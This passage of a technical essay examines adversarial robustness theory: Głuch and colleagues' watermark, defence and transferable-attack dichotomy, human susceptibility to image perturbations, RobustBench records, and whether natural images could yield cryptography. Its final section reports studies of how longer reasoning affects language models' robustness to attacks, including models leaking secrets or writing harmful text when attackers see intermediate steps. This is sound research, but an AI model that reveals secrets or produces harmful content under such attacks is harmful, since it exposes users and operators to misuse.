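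These two distributions are far apart, but small tests cannot distinguish them, and the pair exists even if P equals NP. It has no cryptographic value, because anyone with 20 gigabytes of storage can keep the same list and look strings up in it. A proof that adaptive hardness implies one-way functions would therefore have to use more than the merged attacker's success against smaller classifiers.

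### Arbitrary inputs and the right to flag them

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) later studied adaptive attackers under different rules. The attacker may submit any input, however far from a natural one, but the defender may flag inputs as suspicious. An attack succeeds only if it causes errors and its inputs look natural to the defender. Every input has a true label, even if it never occurs naturally.

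These rules can make a hard task easy. In the noisy-code task of Theorem 5.7, no efficient learner can classify the attacked strings if the LPN assumption is true. But almost all of these strings lie outside both the code and its shifted copy, and a learner can find both sets from samples. A defender that flags every string outside the two sets catches the attack and never flags a natural input. An attacker that avoids the flag has to submit strings that the defender classifies correctly.

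Florian Tramèr proved that, in the usual setting of small perturbations, detecting attacked inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly if one ignores computing time. Computing time matters a great deal in the noisy-code task, where detection takes only Gaussian elimination.

### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

Głuch and colleagues began with a different question, whether robustness conflicts with watermarking. The owner of a model can try to prove that someone has copied it by preparing secret questions that the copy gets wrong but an independently trained model gets right. A good defence against unusual inputs could destroy such a watermark, and they found that a third possibility also has to be considered.

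Let S be a circuit size that is enough to learn a classifier with error at most ε. A "small" party has a size somewhat below √S/log S. In simplified form, the three possibilities are:

| Scheme | What its maker produces | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A model with error at most ε, and secret questions | Small parties with a copy of the model get more than 2ε of the questions wrong and cannot tell them from natural inputs, but some party of size S without the model answers them well |
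| Defence | A model with error at most ε, and an alarm | A small attacker either causes an error of at most 7ε or sets off the alarm, which stays silent on natural inputs |
| Transferable attack | Questions only | Every defender of size S gets more than 2ε of them wrong and cannot tell them from natural inputs |

At least one of the three exists for every learnable classification task. (Formally, this holds for a certain share of input lengths, not for all of them.)

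The proof uses a game between parties that make watermarks and parties that try to remove them. By the min-max theorem, each side has a best randomized strategy. If the removers' strategy does well, it gives a defence. The defender publishes an ordinary trained model and runs the removal strategy on every incoming batch of inputs. The defender raises an alarm if the strategy detects an attack or if its answers often differ from the model's.

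If the makers succeed, their questions look natural and fool every small party, even one that holds the model. These questions form a watermark if some party of size S can answer them without the model, and a transferable attack if none can.

Głuch and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this. If attackers have a computing budget of T, a defender should use about T², which is enough for a defence whenever one exists under their assumptions. They add that failure at this budget is evidence for a transferable attack. However, the theorem only proves that a suitable circuit exists, and the game has exponentially many strategies, too many to search. A failed attempt with T² steps of ordinary training is therefore weak evidence, since a circuit of that size might still work.

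### What a transferable attack implies

The natural inputs and a transferable attack's inputs form a far-but-indistinguishable pair if the attacker is no larger than the defenders it fools. By definition, the defenders cannot tell the two kinds of input apart. The inputs are statistically different because a learned classifier is wrong on at most ε of the natural inputs and on more than 2ε of the attack's inputs, so checking whether the classifier is wrong separates them by more than ε. This check requires the true labels, but statistical distance allows any test, including ones the defenders cannot run.

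The size condition puts the two sides in the order that cryptography needs, which the merged attacker lacks. Głuch and colleagues warn that their pair still may not yield a pseudorandom generator, because producing the inputs requires access to samples from the task, which the standard construction doesn't have.

For samplable tasks, the remedy used for Theorem 9.1 should work here too. That remedy is a function that draws the task itself and outputs labelled samples along with the input. Given enough samples, an observer with unlimited time can determine the distribution of natural inputs almost exactly, and hence the attack's distribution as well, so the two distributions stay statistically far apart. If the task is not samplable, the attack may exist without any one-way function.

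### An attack or a defence at a quadratic gap

In the 2026 version of their paper, Gluch and colleagues, now including Goldwasser and Struss, show that two of the three possibilities, a transferable attack and a defence, are enough if one side has circuits of size S and its opponents have circuits of size about √S.

Watermarks don't need to be a separate case, because a watermark's questions are already a transferable attack against small defenders. The questions fool every small party that holds the model, so they also fool every small party that does not. Applying this observation to the older theorem gives weak guarantees, so Gluch and colleagues prove the result directly with a new game.

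In this game, an attacker produces an input, and a defender labels it and decides whether to flag it. The defender's payoff is a suitably weighted sum of its probability of labeling correctly and its advantage in distinguishing the attacker's inputs from natural ones. If the value of the game is low, some mixture of attackers keeps both terms small against every defender, which makes the mixture a transferable attack.

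If the value is high, some mixture of defenders does well against every attacker. This is not yet a defence, because a defence has to publish a model before the attacker moves. The defender therefore publishes an ordinary learned model f and keeps the mixture for flagging. It tosses a private coin to choose between two rules:

- Flag the input if the mixture finds it suspicious.
- Flag the input if the mixture's label differs from f's label.

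Suppose an attacker makes f err often. If the mixture detects the attack, the first rule catches it. Otherwise, the mixture labels most of the attacker's inputs correctly, so it disagrees with f on many of the inputs f gets wrong, and the second rule flags those. On natural inputs, f and the mixture are usually both right, so they seldom disagree.

The gap is quadratic because, as before, a mixture that works against all circuits of size T needs about T × log T members, each of size about T. Its total size is therefore T², up to logarithmic factors.

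Gluch and colleagues compare their guarantees with the older proof's at two settings. The "flag gap" is the difference between how often defenders flag the attack's inputs and how often they flag natural ones.

| Setting and proof | Attack: errors it forces (higher is better) | Attack: largest flag gap (lower is better) | Defence: errors an attacker can force (lower is better) | Defence: flag gap if it detects the attack (higher is better) |
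|---|---|---|---|---|
| First setting, older proof | 21% | 58% | 92% | 0.05% |
| First setting, new proof | 21% | 2% | 54% | 0.1% |
| Second setting, older proof | 10% | 80% | 44% | 0.0005% |
| Second setting, new proof | 10% | 1% | 25% | 0.005% |

The new attack is much harder to notice, but the defences are still weak. In the first setting, an attacker may make the published model wrong 54 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. In the second, the flag rates may differ by only 0.005 percentage points, and noticing that difference can take more than a hundred million inputs. The theorem guarantees one of the two outcomes at each input length, so it can guarantee either one alone only for about half of all lengths.

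The transferable attack here is quadratically larger than the defenders it fools, so it does not meet the size condition for a far-but-indistinguishable pair. This dichotomy therefore does not yield cryptography, unlike Theorem 9.1.

Some simple tasks have much better defences than the general theorem provides. Suppose inputs are whole numbers drawn uniformly from a large range, and the label is 1 if the number is at least some secret threshold. The defender trains a model on samples and flags every number between the largest sample labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. The model can be wrong only in this interval. If training gets within 1 per cent of the true threshold with 99 per cent probability, at most 3 per cent of natural inputs fall there on average. To cause an error rate of 25 per cent, an attacker must place at least 25 per cent of its inputs in the interval, however much computing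 power it has.

Głuch and colleagues prove a similar result for every class of functions with a bounded VC dimension, which measures how many inputs the class can label in every possible way. Learning tasks for these classes have a defence that withstands attackers of any size, and the defender's size grows only polynomially with the VC dimension and 1/ε.

### Building transferable attacks

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* also gives an example in which the attacker uses less computation than the defenders. Points lie on a circle, and a secret line through the centre divides them into two classes. Half the inputs are encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The attacker learns the line to within ε in about 1/ε steps, then submits encrypted points close to it. Defenders with somewhat less than 1/ε² steps have an error of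 at least about 10ε² on natural inputs. For ε = 0.01 this is 0.1 per cent, but they misclassify about 5 per cent of the attacker's inputs.

The defenders cannot notice the attack because encryption hides where the points lie. However, the example is not quite a classification task, because the answers are also encrypted and one label has many valid encryptions.

Gluch and colleagues construct a true classification task using ordinary public-key encryption. A natural input consists of a public key, a bit y and an encryption of y. Its label is y, so a learner only has to read the bit. For any other input with the same key, the true label is the bit obtained by decrypting the ciphertext with the secret key. The attacker takes a natural input and replaces the readable bit with a random one. No efficient defender can tell whether the readable bit still matches the encrypted one, so the altered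 input looks natural to defenders and they label it correctly only half the time.

The attacker changes at most one bit of a natural input, so this attack is also a small perturbation.

One-way functions are enough for a transferable attack on a classification task. The task in Theorem 7.5 has such an attack if the encoded pair, not the label bit, determines the true label. A defender could notice the original attacker, which sets the label bit to 0, because the share of inputs starting with 0 rises from 50 to 100 per cent. But if the attacker replaces the bit with a random one, the inputs look natural to anyone without the key k, and no efficient defender can recover the label.

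Gluch and colleagues also show how to add such a weakness to any classification task. They attach a public key and an encryption of 0 to every natural input. They define the true label as the original label, reversed if the ciphertext decrypts to 1. Natural inputs therefore keep their labels, but an attacker can replace the ciphertext with an encryption of a random bit.

A critic could object that these attacks depend on how the definition labels inputs that never occur naturally. If someone attached an unusual ciphertext to a photograph of a cat, most people would still call it a cat, but in the modified task the correct label depends on the secret key and may be "dog". The construction shows that an undetectable attack is possible in principle, but it gives little reason to expect one in tasks where people agree on the labels of unusual inputs.

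### Tasks with many correct answers

The dichotomy relies on each input having only one correct label, so if f and the mixture disagree, at least one of them is wrong. When a question has many correct answers, the second flagging rule no longer works, because f and the mixture can disagree and both be right, and a defender that sees only samples may have no way to check their answers.

The theorem itself also fails for such tasks, at least when the gap is slightly less than quadratic. The counterexample is the earlier task in which every correct answer is a harder question. Under the same cryptographic assumptions, an attacker that queries a published model can make it err about a quarter of the time without noticeably raising the flag rate, so the task has no defence. It has no transferable attack either, because a defender that waits for the question can answer it in slightly more than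 √S steps.

The obstacle here is that a defence must publish a model, and the theorem limits the model's computation per question to well below √S. Without this limit, the waiting defender could publish its waiting procedure as the model. The order of the quantifiers "each attacker" and "one defender" is not the obstacle, because the same waiting defender beats every attacker of size proportional to S.

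Gluch and colleagues call a defence "active" if the defender computes after seeing the question. They also construct a version in which the scarce resource is data instead of time. Each question proves possession of some number of digital signatures, called its level, and a correct answer to a question of level ℓ must prove possession of at least √ℓ more. Nobody can forge signatures, so each one has to come from a sample.

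Suppose the defender trains on a million samples and keeps 250,000 signatures, while the attacker may draw at most 250,000 samples and so cannot create a question above level 250,000. To answer a question at that level, the defender needs 250,500 signatures, so it collects 500 more from about 4,000 fresh samples. A model published in advance cannot collect more signatures, and an attacker that queries it repeatedly can find a question that requires more than the model has.

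Active defences have no comparable advantage in classification, because a defender could publish an ordinary model and use the active defence only to flag inputs, either when it detects an attack or when its label differs from the model's. The result is an ordinary defence about as large as the active defence's training and answering phases combined. The construction therefore cannot show whether some classification task has neither an attack nor a defence when the gap is smaller than quadratic. It is also unknown whether tasks with many correct answers always have an attack or a defence when the gap is quadratic or larger.

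## What the theorems say about real classifiers

Small changes to an image still fool neural networks that otherwise classify it well. Degwekar and colleagues use their theorem to suggest an optimistic explanation, in four steps:

1. People classify images robustly, so a robust classifier for images exists.
2. If it were hard to learn such a classifier, the image task would yield a one-way function, and perhaps public-key encryption.
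3. It would be very surprising if natural images yielded either.
4. So an efficient learner can find a robust classifier, and "we just haven't figured out the right algorithm yet".

Only the second step has a proof, and the proof requires a single attacker that defeats every efficient learner. The first step is a claim about human vision, which psychologists can test, and the third is an intuition.

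### How robust people are

Researchers have tried in several experiments to fool people with attacks designed for neural networks. In an early one, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), participants saw each image for less than a tenth of a second. The attacks lowered their accuracy by about 10 per cent, according to *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023). For comparison, the experimenters also added the same perturbation upside down, so that it no longer lined up with the picture's details.

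Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, ran a similar test with 38 people, who had to choose between two classes such as cat and dog. The attacked images caused about 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than the upside-down controls. Each colour value could change by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is large by the field's standards. When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they misclassified 13.5 per cent of the attacked images and 8.9 per cent of the controls. Some of this difference may arise because the perturbation hides parts of the animal.

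Three further experiments used changes of 2 to 16 levels and no time limit. Almost 1,200 participants saw two slightly different versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. They chose the version altered to push networks towards "cat" about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. People are therefore sensitive to some of the same signals as networks. But participants were not asked what the picture showed, so the experiments do not show that people misclassified it.

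The same caution applies to *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), in which 200 people guessed how a machine had labelled distorted handwritten digits. Although 89 per cent of them did better than chance, a person can guess that a machine will read a 4 as a 7 and still see a 4. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes even this agreement, finding that it fell almost to chance under tighter controls on the images and the answer options.

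Attacks computed on robustly trained networks affect people far more strongly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people images for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab, fitted best. Perturbations from an ordinary network barely changed the answers, but perturbations of the same size from a robust network changed about 90 per cent of them. Random guessing would produce nearly as many errors, but when the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. Longer viewing, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

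These perturbations were fairly large, with a Euclidean length of up to 30. A length of 30 corresponds to changing each of the image's 150,528 colour values by about 8 per cent of its range. The standard robustness test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, allows a length of about 6 for an image of this size.

People do better on CIFAR-10, a standard test with smaller changes. It uses tiny photographs in ten classes, and the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team then classified those 2,629 images. Assuming people would also be right on every image the network got right, their average accuracy on the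 whole set is about 90 per cent.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had changed what they showed. Some no longer contained a recognisable object, and the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer on 39 per cent of the invalid images. Degwekar and colleagues' definition uses the original label, so if an attacked image of a horse now looks like a deer, "deer" still counts as an error. Benchmarks therefore record some errors that few people would want to correct.

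The figure of 90 per cent comes from only three participants and probably overstates human robustness. A robust classifier has to be right on every point in the ball, but the participants were tested only on attacks computed against networks, because nobody can compute an attack directly on a human brain. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figure does not show how people would do against attacks designed to fool humans.

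The theorem requires only that people are right on most outputs of one fixed attacker and that every efficient learner does clearly worse. The first step of the optimistic argument is therefore plausible for small perturbations, but it fails for perturbations as large as those of Gaziv and colleagues.

Robust classifiers also do not have to sort images as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which examined robust ImageNet networks.

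### Could natural images yield cryptography?

The theorem applies to a family of tasks, and Degwekar and colleagues do not say which family natural image classification belongs to. Telling cats from dogs is one task. Drawing two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random gives 499,500 possible tasks, still few enough for a learner to store a robust classifier for each.

A much larger family of tasks might include animals that never existed but could have. Drawing a task from it might require running something like evolution again. The one-way function in the proof has to do this too, so it could be far too slow to compute, and the hardness of the task would then be useless for cryptography.

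Xiao's argument that physical processes are efficient computations is convincing for a single photograph, which light and a camera produce in a fraction of a second. It is less convincing for the categories, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce them. A process that long might even produce "deep" task descriptions, the rare kind on which Hirahara and Nanashima's learner is slow.

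Even if a suitable family exists, the optimistic argument depends on the intuition that images contain no one-way functions, since Theorem 9.1 yields only those. This intuition is weaker than the one that images contain no public-key encryption. Public-key encryption needs a hidden trapdoor, like the sparse checks in the noisy-code task, and it would be strange to find one in photographs of animals. A one-way function only has to be hard to undo. Engineers design hash functions by scrambling bits until the input is hard to recover, and a natural process might scramble its inputs too.

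The function in the proof outputs a set of labelled pictures and one attacked picture. It may well be infeasible to find random bits that reproduce all of them exactly. The third step would then be false, and the argument would give no reason to believe that a robust classifier can be learned. Image classification could still be easy, because a learner needs only the class bit.

Human vision does not settle this either. Evolution could have given the human visual system an equivalent of the key in Theorem 7.5, some information that no efficient learner can extract from labelled photographs. But people quickly learn to recognise things that did not exist while their visual system evolved, such as bicycles. Whatever evolution supplied must therefore be quite general, which makes it less like a key to one task.

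Data made by people can contain cryptography. Suppose a company stores encrypted emails with readable subject lines and wants to sort them by topic. A learner can use the subject lines. If an attacker overwrites them, someone with the key can still find the topic by decrypting the message, but if the encryption is secure, no efficient learner can find it. This task closely resembles the one in Theorem 7.5, although the company did not design it to be hard. A database that replaces names with keyed hashes has the same problem if the label depends on the name.

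Encrypted material makes a task hard only if the label depends on it. A classifier can ignore an encrypted message in the corner of a cat photograph, because the photograph still shows a cat. The email example is consistent with the theorem, since the task yields a one-way function only because someone put encryption into it. But the example shows that the optimistic argument cannot cover all real data, and the argument is most plausible where people can see the answer without a key.

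The optimistic argument also needs a way to decide which tasks are natural. Most people would call it artificial to add a ciphertext to a task, as Gluch and colleagues do, but the argument contains no definition of "natural" that excludes such tasks.

### What the conclusion would be worth

Even if every step is right, the conclusion is only that some learner runs in polynomial time, which may still be too slow. Bartoldson and colleagues' work on CIFAR-10 gives an idea of how large the cost could be. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, attacking the images during training. They then fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of error that combines performance on ordinary and attacked images. For artificial images of perfect quality, it is

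L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues use this formula to predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90 per cent, close to their estimate for people.

One study estimates that training a classifier to match human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as its best model took. That is about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. The estimate extrapolates a long way from one type of network and one training method, and a better algorithm could make it irrelevant. But if it is right for present methods, waiting for faster computers will not be enough to reach human performance.

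The theorem also doesn't cover attacks tailored to a particular network, which matter most in practice. AutoAttack, the standard test of robustness, runs four such attacks on the network under test. Even if images yield no one-way function, an attacker who studies the trained network may still defeat it.

In practice, the closest thing to a universal attacker is an attack that transfers between networks. Veerabadran and colleagues note that perturbations computed on one network often fool others, including networks with a different architecture or different training data. But a universal attacker must also defeat learners that know about it and train on its outputs, and fooling ordinarily trained networks does not show that an attack can do this.

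### Explanations other than computation

Bubeck and colleagues listed computational hardness as one of four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable. If it is not the reason, several others remain:

- **Too little data.** Robust learning can need more samples than ordinary learning, as Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed for two bell-shaped distributions, but the counting theorem suggests that the shortage is moderate rather than extreme.
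- **Concentration of measure.** In high dimensions, almost every input may lie close to one that the classifier gets wrong. Bubeck and colleagues doubt that this makes robust image classification impossible, because people manage it fairly well.
- **Predictive but fragile features.** Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that people barely notice and small changes can reverse. This explains why ordinary training gives fragile networks, but not why training on attacked images still leaves so many errors.
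- **Training methods.** A good algorithm may exist that nobody has found, which is the explanation that Degwekar and colleagues favour for natural tasks.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once. For example, a network may use fragile features because its training method does not penalise them, and more data might help it learn better ones.

### Robust accuracy since 2019

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, records how many attacked images the best networks classify correctly. The table shows the best result on CIFAR-10 up to each year, for attacks that can change each colour value by up to 8 levels. Each result is the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced on that network.

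| Year | Best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |
| April 2026 | 73.71% |

The record has therefore risen by about 14 percentage points since 2019, but not at all since 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July review of 186 models from the leaderboard, confirms that the newest dates from 2024. The pause may be because researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, not because they have run out of ideas.

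On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy is 42.66 per cent, which RobustBench reports for a model published in 2023. On ImageNet, where each colour value may change by up to 4 levels, Bunzel gives a record of 62.12 per cent, but this may be too high. The ImageNet model uses a method called MeanSparse, and stronger attacks have already lowered the measured robust accuracy of MeanSparse models from 75.28 to 73.10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 44.78 to 42.25 per cent on CIFAR-100.

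Robust models are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered inputs. The ImageNet record holder classifies 78.80 per cent of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary network reaches 91 per cent. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

Much of the recent progress on CIFAR-10 came from artificial training images. The 2024 record holder used 300 million of them, compared with the 50,000 real training images in CIFAR-10. RobustBench lists this model as using no extra data because the image generators are themselves trained on CIFAR-10, so they can add little new information about what cats or ships look like. The gain therefore suggests that earlier methods did not make full use of the original 50,000 images, and that the training method limited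 their results more than a shortage of data did.

A high enough score can show that a task is not hard in the sense of Definition 4.5. If AutoAttack comes close to the best possible attack, then the best CIFAR-10 network is right on nearly 74 per cent of images against any attacker within the limit, including one fixed in advance. A universal attacker would have to hold all efficient learners to about 10 per cent, the rate of random guessing among ten classes, and even the 2018 record was well above that. Part of the task could still be hard despite the high average, for example if an attacker could make cats and dogs impossible to tell apart while ships and frogs stayed easy.

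Theorem 9.1 derives a one-way function from a gap like the one that remains between people, at about 90 per cent, and networks, at 74 per cent, but only if one fixed attacker produces the gap against every efficient learner. AutoAttack does not meet this condition because it adapts to each network, and networks might do much better against any single fixed attack.

A plateau would be weaker evidence than a rise, because it would show only that the methods people have tried are no longer improving. The theorem concerns every efficient learner, including those nobody has invented. It also describes behavior as inputs grow, whereas each benchmark has a fixed image size. For a fixed size, there is no difference between polynomial and exponential time.

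### More computation for each answer

All the networks above use roughly the same amount of computation on every image. Language models can use more on a difficult input by writing a longer chain of reasoning before they answer. Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer reasoning made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini models more robust to many kinds of attack.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) tested the idea on open-source models. When only the final answer counted, longer reasoning improved robustness or left it unchanged. When the attacker could also see the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust to all three kinds of attack tested. One likely reason is that a model has more chances to reveal a secret or write something harmful when it writes more steps.

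The benefit of extra computation also depends on how the model was trained. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compared vision-language models with little, moderate or heavy training on attacked inputs. Extra computation helped most when the model was already robust. The proposed explanation is that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. If so, longer reasoning can add to robust training but is a poor substitute for it.

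Gluch and colleagues present their result on active defences as formal evidence that extra computation can help, but the result is about tasks with many correct answers, not classification.

These findings do not conflict with the win-win theorem, because its definition of hardness allows a classifier any polynomial running time on each input. On a task that is hard in this sense, longer reasoning would leave accuracy at chance unless the reasoning became infeasibly long. If longer reasoning defeats a particular attack, that attack is not universal for the task. Most attacks on language models fall outside the theorem, since the attacker can write any text instead of making a small change to a given input.
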